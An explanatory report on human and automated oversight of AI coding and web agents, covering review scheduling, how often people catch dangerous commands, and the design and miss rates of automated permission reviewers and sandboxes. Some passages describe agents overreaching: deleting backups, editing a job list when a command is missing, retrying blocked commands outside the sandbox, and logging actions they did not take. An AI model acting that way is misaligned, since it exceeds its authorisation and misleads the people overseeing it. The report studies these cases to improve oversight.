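The dollar comparison treats each action separately, but an agent usually builds on its earlier steps, so an error that nobody notices takes more and more work to repair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a conceptual model of how many actions people should review. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. If they do spread, it can be best to review only some actions. In one example, it is worth reviewing about a fifth of the actions even though the harm per action is only a third of the cost of review.

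That model leaves open where in a task the reviews should come. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first ran a small study to guide the design of their own model. Eight people each used existing agents for five tasks, which included filling an online grocery cart, booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, because the agent could go wrong early and waste the rest of the run. But they didn't want to check everything either. If that were necessary, one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

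Participants usually dealt with errors in the same way. They looked at the final result to *confirm* that it was right. If it wasn't, they read through the steps from the start to *diagnose* where the agent had first gone wrong. They then told it how to *correct* that step and waited for it to *redo* everything from there. All 40 trials reached the confirmation stage, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

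Zhou and colleagues used this cycle to schedule checks. Each step has some probability of being correct, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. At a check, the agent stops and the user looks at the work so far. Unlike a permission prompt, this kind of check-in asks the user to judge finished steps instead of a proposed command.

Let T[i, j] be the expected time needed to finish the task correctly if the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. Let V(j) be the lowest expected time from step j to the end, given the best choice of later checks. Then T[i, j] is the sum of:

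- the time to confirm step j;
- the probability that all steps from i + 1 to j are correct, multiplied by V(j);
- for each step m that might contain the first error, the probability of that error multiplied by the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct step m and redo steps m to j, plus V(m − 1).

The last term is V(m − 1) because the user has verified everything before the error and must choose the next check from that point. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when they compare schedules, since the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

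The calculation works backwards from the last step. There is always a check at the end, so V is zero once the user has confirmed that step. The best choice from each earlier step depends only on the results already calculated for the steps after it.

Their example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. From step 4, the only option is to check at step 5:

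T[4, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T[4, 5]) = 1.53

T[4, 5] appears on both sides because if step 5 is wrong, the user ends up back at a verified step 4 and faces the same choice again. From step 3, the user can wait until the end or add a check at step 4. The probability that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The two options cost:

T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + T[3, 5]) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53) = 2.39

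T[3, 4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

A single check at the end is therefore better from step 3. The extra check would find nothing 85 per cent of the time, and when it did find an error, it would save the agent only one more step of rework. By the same formula, however, the extra check would be worthwhile if confirming took less than about a third of a unit, or if redoing a step took about five units.

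For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time or less, but only a single check at the end when each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. So the time-saving case for checks along the way gets weaker as agents improve.

### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. They fixed how long the agent took and where it made its mistake, so that trials differed mainly in when the checks happened. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5, 91 and 93 per cent per step. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. They varied the order and changed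 the content, for example from office supplies to fitness equipment.

Average completion time fell 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. Users spent more time on confirmation in total, but the agent spent 22 per cent less time redoing work, and users spent 17 per cent less time diagnosing errors. Each confirmation was 38 per cent quicker, since users had to consider only the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checks along the way, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

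These results are evidence against leaving all review to the end, even when every mistake is fixable. Checks along the way helped most when the agent went wrong early, cutting completion time by about 29 per cent. They cut it by about 2 per cent for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5 per cent for late errors. One early check might therefore provide much of the benefit, though the experiment didn't test that schedule separately. In the overnight update, the developer might look at the first package before she leaves, in case the agent has misunderstood the job and is about to repeat the mistake in forty others.

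The average saving probably overstates what users would gain. All 144 pairs of trials in the comparison contained a planted error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and in those runs the extra checks would only take time. Participants also knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and each session lasted about 15 minutes. Someone who supervises agents all day may read the intermediate checks no more carefully than they read permission prompts.

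The model also treats earlier steps as correct once the user has checked them. But in 5 of the 40 trials in the formative study, participants missed an error, partly because it wasn't always clear what counted as wrong. If a user approves a faulty step at an early check, later diagnosis starts after that step and may never find the cause.

The model measures the seriousness of an error only by time, so a wrong item in a shopping cart counts the same as a wrong flight booking if they take equally long to redo. Participants disagreed. One wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for groceries, even though the shopping agents often failed. A schedule based on error rates alone would therefore often interrupt people about things they consider trivial.

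The model also relies on the agent being able to redo any work it gets wrong, which isn't possible when an action is irreversible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

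## Whether people examine what they approve

Several experiments in 2026 measured how many bad actions people catch at an approval prompt or how many errors they find in finished work. In the largest experiment, people missed most of the dangerous commands at the prompt. People who checked finished work found roughly half of the errors. When they missed one, they were often still confident in the work.

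### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

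The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
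| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. To achieve that increase, the testers would have had to answer every prompt.

The testers also refused only about 5 per cent of the commands that the reviewer wrongly allowed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The testers and the reviewer apparently tend to mistake the same commands for harmless ones, so a team can't assume that one check will catch what the other misses.

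Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but testers were already letting through about five in six dangerous commands early on. In Turan's simulation, a fresh reviewer catches everything, so sending fewer prompts restores perfect attention. With Anthropic's testers, it would restore a catch rate of only about 17 per cent, well below the 37 per cent at which asking first became cheaper in the cost illustration. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomised, so the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

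### How far the result applies

Anthropic published the experiment to support making the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, and no outside group has repeated it. The testers had no deadline, and they had nothing to lose from a bad command because they weren't working on their own projects. Developers might read more carefully when their own database is at risk, or less carefully when they have a deadline.

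The experiment also counted only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the comparison needs a separate measure of how often the reviewer blocks safe actions. The result is a good argument for replacing the approver with an automated reviewer. But no one reviewed the work afterwards, so the result is not evidence that a person reading the log later would do better than the testers did.

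Anthropic also examined sessions from people's own projects in May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own setting, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual-approval figure even if they read every prompt.

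People did much better at judging approval prompts in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action caught 60 per cent of these, the rate used in the cost comparison. They also allowed 94 per cent of the actions that the task required, so they weren't just refusing everything.

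Several differences could explain the gap between 60 and 13.6 per cent. The prompts in the simulated day described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, while the testers saw a command. More than a third of the actions in the simulated day were overreaching, the session ended after 18 prompts, and participants had no other work to do. Developers who use coding agents are in a situation closer to Anthropic's experiment, with an occasional dangerous command among many routine ones. Whether to approve some of the overreaching actions was also a matter of taste. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was away.

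The study also tested giving people fewer prompts. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group asked about every action, but refused only 54 per cent of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and received an average of 10.9 prompts each. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked about every action.

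Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is limited because some people in the third group joined later and were not randomly assigned, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Still, these results give no evidence that people read prompts more carefully when they see ten instead of 18.

### What users refuse

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. Neither this rate nor the 93 per cent that Salerno and colleagues cite can show that alone, because if one action in a thousand is bad, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention, because users should have refused every one.

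Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. This suggests that people engage more with a question about the task than with a question about a command. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a user may reject a plan only to get a different approach. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers stepped in more often over misunderstood tasks than over risky commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also describes developers who revise plans with an agent to steer it away from problems before it begins.

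But approving a plan can't replace every later check. In the overnight update, the plan might list forty packages to update but not mention deleting backups, because the agent decides to do that only when the disk fills up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who trusts the plan in this way may feel less need to look at the agent's actions.

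Many users have also turned off some or all prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Some of these may run on disposable machines, where bypassing checks is sensible, but Anthropic's figure doesn't separate them. In the rest, the user can't catch a bad command at the prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost any command. People who are tired of trivial requests may switch off the important ones as well, and the formula in the cost illustration leaves out this effect of frequent prompts.

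### From approving to watching

People who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to examine how automatic approval and interruptions change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

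A *turn* runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. A session can contain many turns, so the two sets of percentages have different units. They also don't show that the interruptions happened in the sessions with automatic approval. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

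Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably not interrupt more often.

Interruptions could rise without users becoming more watchful. Suppose a user objects to one of the agent's actions every ten turns. She can refuse it when the agent asks for confirmation, but she has to interrupt if approval is automatic. Her interruptions therefore rise when she switches to automatic approval, even though she catches as many problems as before. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to count refusals and interruptions together.

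Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

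The reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, though the list is incomplete and Claude sorted the reasons itself. A low number of interruptions isn't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

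To test whether people catch more harmful actions by watching an agent than by approving its actions, researchers would have to show both groups the same planted harmful actions and count how many each group stopped. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises the closest evidence, a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method of supervision affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

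### Checking the work afterwards

A later reviewer can spend minutes on the agent's work instead of seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code for two of the tasks had a *silent defect*, a mistake that the supplied checks didn't catch. According to the instructions, those checks covered only basic functionality.

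Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of these failures. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants tested something relevant to the requirements in 40 cases and produced a result that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the result meant.

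Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill in the programming language also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

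After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that telling reviewers what they missed could help them more than another general warning.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive.

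The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another, so 39 per cent is not a general rate. All the defects came from short exercises, and a real project has far more code to read.

Reviewers of other kinds of work read a *trace*, the agent's account of its steps, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants affected noticed.

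In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to an online food order, but the agent had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Even a careful reviewer can be misled if the record is the agent's own description of what it did.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The flowchart may also have contributed, because it makes the agent's process look tidy, and participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

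Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. In the third study, each participant judged four finished tasks with the old interface and four with the new one. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the old interface and 77 per cent with the new one. With 12 participants, that difference is too small to mean much.

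Participants judged 48 answers with each interface, half of them wrong. According to the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old interface. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

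Better displays help more when the agent's mistakes produce error messages. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a developer who used a visual trace to find three errors, highlighted in red, that had kept an agent from finishing a web page, and who worked out that the agent needed permission to write files. A wrong assumption about the price of an aquarium ticket doesn't produce an error message, so the display has nothing to highlight unless someone already suspects the assumption is wrong.

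The cost illustration assumed that later review catches half of all bad actions. In these experiments, review caught 39 per cent of defects in code and 54 per cent of wrong answers from the web. At 39 per cent, later review would cost about $7.30 per action instead of $6.53, still less than the $8.84 for a prompt with an inattentive approver. People would need to catch about 29 per cent, instead of 37 per cent, of bad actions at the prompt for asking first to be cheaper. This substitution is rough because a coding mistake is different from a dangerous command.

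The assumed cost of later review, five cents an action, looks too low for a reviewer who works one action at a time. Ten minutes of a developer's time costs $12 at the rate used in the illustration, so a ten-minute review would have to cover 240 actions to bring the cost down to five cents each. That may be realistic for a list of changed files after an overnight job, but it is less realistic when the reviewer has to work out what could be wrong with each change, as participants did when they caught silent defects. Participants also knew that checking was part of the job. A colleague who opens the overnight update and sees that all the tests passed may check less than they did.

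### Fewer approvals, with reasons

Mitchell and colleagues want to improve approval instead of giving it up. They argue that people have to be involved while the agent works, because reviewing its output afterwards can't reliably catch its mistakes. But they also argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. They therefore propose to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and to make people think about those decisions when they come up.

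For routine work, an organisation would specify what the agent may do without approval, and the agent would present related changes together for review. For high-stakes decisions, the software would show the approver a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It might also have the approver record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence the decision.

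Their position paper includes no experiment on whether such questions work for agents. The evidence on attention somewhat supports combining the two measures. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing fewer ordinary prompts would probably not be enough. In the programming study, the people who caught silent defects had usually worked out what might be wrong and tested it, which a good question could encourage.

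Asking the approver a question could also produce an empty answer, since someone in a hurry can type "looks fine" or have the agent write the reason. Participants in the programming study often asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for, and the web agent's list of assumptions left people more confident but no better at finding errors. A question may help only if the approver knows enough to answer it.

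On the figures in the cost illustration, a question that takes two minutes to answer, or $2.40 of a developer's time, would have to raise the share of bad actions caught from 13.6 to about 36 per cent to do as well as a quick click. Asking it could be worthwhile for an action that nobody can reverse, where later review recovers nothing, but clearly not for a routine edit.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough to make it practical to require a reasoned approval for each one. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of tool calls through its public API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 tool calls might need to ask for a reasoned approval only twice. Claude made the estimate from limited context, and the share will vary between jobs.

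Users may resist harder prompts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people like systems less when they discourage overreliance. Since many Claude Code users already bypass simple prompts, an organisation would probably have to enforce harder ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the approver be someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. In the overnight update, a colleague would approve the change to the live database, since the developer wants her job finished.

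They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. A team could test its own approvers with prompts that look dangerous but run nothing, and see how many they catch before deciding which prompts to keep. It could also plant errors in finished work to test the people who review it later. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

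## Automated reviewers that replace the user's approval

An automated reviewer that decides in the user's place isn't subject to fatigue. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer blocked the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. The reviewer can still make other mistakes. It may correctly identify an action as dangerous but wrongly classify it as approved by the user, and it can't always predict a command's effects from its text.

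### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that hands approvals to an automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. With a few exceptions, Claude Code takes each action through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. The user's own permission rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the action run.
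2. Actions that only read, such as searching files, run without review. So do edits inside the working directory, apart from edits to a protected list of files that includes Git's own records and Claude Code's settings.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter gives a single yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same information again, but this time it reasons through the case before deciding.
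5. If the second look also ends in a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When Anthropic described the design in March 2026, an unattended run ended at that point because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps an overnight run from being cut short, but an agent that is repeatedly blocked no longer has to stop.

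In the overnight update, the agent's edits to the package list would pass at the second step. The install command would go to the fast filter, which should allow it because the default rules permit packages that the project already declares. If the agent then tried to delete the backups to free disk space, the rule against irreversibly destroying files that predate the session should block it. The agent might clear its own temporary files instead, and none of these steps would wake the developer.

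The classifier sees only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. But without this information, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

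Claude Code also suspends broad permission rules that users set earlier, such as one that allows any Python program, while auto mode is on and restores them afterwards. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that one of these can allow a destructive option that the rule's writer didn't foresee. A separate setting sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short delay to each.

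If the classifier returns no usable answer, perhaps because a request failed, Claude Code denies the action. An outage therefore holds up work but doesn't let actions through unchecked.

### Loose requests and missed dangers

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls by staff) | Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
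|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents roughly 810 mistaken blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through, to 17 per cent. Anthropic could have kept the stricter filter and accepted more interruptions, so that figure partly reflects a choice about how many interruptions users will tolerate.

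The 17 per cent figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might do worse on those cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as approval for the new action. The classifier's instructions already included a rule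 that a general request doesn't authorise whatever the agent decides to do about it, but the classifier failed to apply it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current documentation, even "you can force-push" is too vague to lift a block, because the user must also name the branch. This moves some of the work back to users, who must write precise instructions to get a risky job done. Auto mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. Such questions could address the main cause of the misses, since asking what "clean up" meant would have settled several of them. Most developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues also wanted to keep this kind of check-in.

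In the earlier cost illustration, a reviewer that misses 17 per cent of bad actions leaves an expected loss of $1.70 per action, excluding the small cost of running it. Later review cost $6.53 and an attentive approver $2.20. But the result depends heavily on the miss rate, which is much higher in tests on harder material.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not its scope, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster with several similar jobs. A fixed rule set which jobs, branches, services or stored files the user had authorised the agent to touch. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 went beyond the authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0 per cent). Among the actions that reached the classifier, it allowed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 per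 cent of the safe ones. At a miss rate of 70.3 per cent, the loss in the cost illustration would be $7.03, slightly more than the loss with later review.

Ji and colleagues say that their figures shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the April version. Their more durable finding is that more than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs. In a real cluster, changing a local list usually wouldn't cancel anything, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the danger of such edits. But some projects keep files that control live systems, and editing those files can have the same effect as running a command.

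Automated reviewers can also miss the danger in a command whose text doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the paper's test projects it removed the source code and its history. An approver that reads only the command can't tell that project from a normal one, so it has to allow the command in both or refuse it in both.

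Caper, an alternative to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace with the network turned off. A separate model then gets a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to open. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8 per cent with auto mode's classifier and in 10.0 per cent when Caper replaced it. On 102 tasks where the damage was hidden inside a tool, the share fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent.

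Wu, Chen and colleagues built the system they were testing, and they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. So the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships. Still, the comparison between harmful tools and harmless copies of them is persuasive. Caper's approver blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless copies without the report and 1.0 per cent with it. Better information made the reviewer both safer and less annoying, which a stricter threshold can't do. But a command may behave differently after its trial run, and the system can't safely try out an action whose whole purpose is to reach the outside world.

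### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex but considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found another way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped to ask about all 720. Overall, OpenAI reports that Auto-review reduces stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

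Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved about 99 per cent of the requests that users had approved. Those users may have been clicking without reading, as many do, so the high agreement shows that the reviewer is unobtrusive, but not that it is safe. The team tested safety mainly on made-up cases, and the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of those in which the agent overreached.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a reviewer that is also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it can read files in the workspace before deciding, such as a script the agent wants to run. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, plus synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran the same case repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this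 to mean the policy was unclear and tightened it. The reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it considers, and about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, gives the nearest figure to these for Claude Code. It reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

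| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets reviewed | Most actions other than reads, in-project edits and pre-approved commands | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that allowlists and the sandbox don't settle |
| What the reviewer can read | User's messages and agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible updates and tool results | Also files in the workspace |
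| Blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed requests | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Interruptions | 9 times longer between them | About 200 times fewer stops | About 7% of chats |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | No published figure |

The products can't be ranked by these numbers, because Anthropic's 0.4 per cent counts only harmless actions, while the rates for Codex and Cursor count everything the reviewer refused, rightly or wrongly. The two reviewers also receive different kinds of requests. If a sandbox allows most actions without review, only the unusual ones reach the reviewer, so a product can have a higher block rate and still interrupt its users less.

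Codex's rate of 3 stops per 10,000 actions and Cursor's rate of interruptions in 7 per cent of chats may be nearly the same. If stops fell at random, a Codex session of about 240 actions would have a 7 per cent chance of at least one. This comparison is a guess, because nobody has published the length of Cursor's chats.

The companies measured their miss rates on different kinds of cases. OpenAI wrote its overreaching cases for the test, whereas Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of synthetic cases than of real ones, though the synthetic cases covered only attempts to send data out. Wu, Chen and colleagues note that most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace, so Codex would not have sent them to its reviewer under its default settings.

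### What the sandbox removes first

In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox prevented far more prompts than the reviewer did. More than nine in ten actions needed no approval because they couldn't reach anything outside the permitted area. OpenAI concludes that a team with too many reviews should first adjust the sandbox's boundary. For example, the team might let the agent write to one more scratch folder or allow the exact command that runs the tests, instead of instructing the reviewer to keep approving the same request.

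Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An automated reviewer needs less preparation because it can judge requests that nobody foresaw. But its protection depends on that judgement, while a sandbox enforces the same limits whatever the agent's reasons are.

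The sandbox and the classifier work well together. Commands that Claude Code runs in its sandbox have no network access by default. The agent lists the internet addresses a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. Approval opens those addresses for that command only. In the overnight update, an install could reach the package registry, but the test suite that followed could not unless the agent asked again.

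But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can still delete the working directory. By default, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule may approve the retry without a prompt. A team that wants a firm limit has to turn these retries off.

Simon Willison, a software developer, argued on his weblog in August 2026 for relying more on restricting what agents can access. He prefers to run them without access to data or tools that could do harm. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims. Adversarial testers have found ways to mislead both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers, which supports some caution.

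### The flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real projects and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious from 7 upwards on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic also found that harm was more frequent with manual approval at every level of severity.

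Users' freedom to choose their own setting could explain the gap, but so could the flagging, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Manual and auto mode sessions might lead to serious harm equally often, while the safety systems flag auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because an attempt that the classifier blocked also looks suspicious. The flagged auto mode sessions would then include many in which nothing happened, and the share with serious harm would be 2.4 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent in manual mode, even if auto mode prevented nothing.

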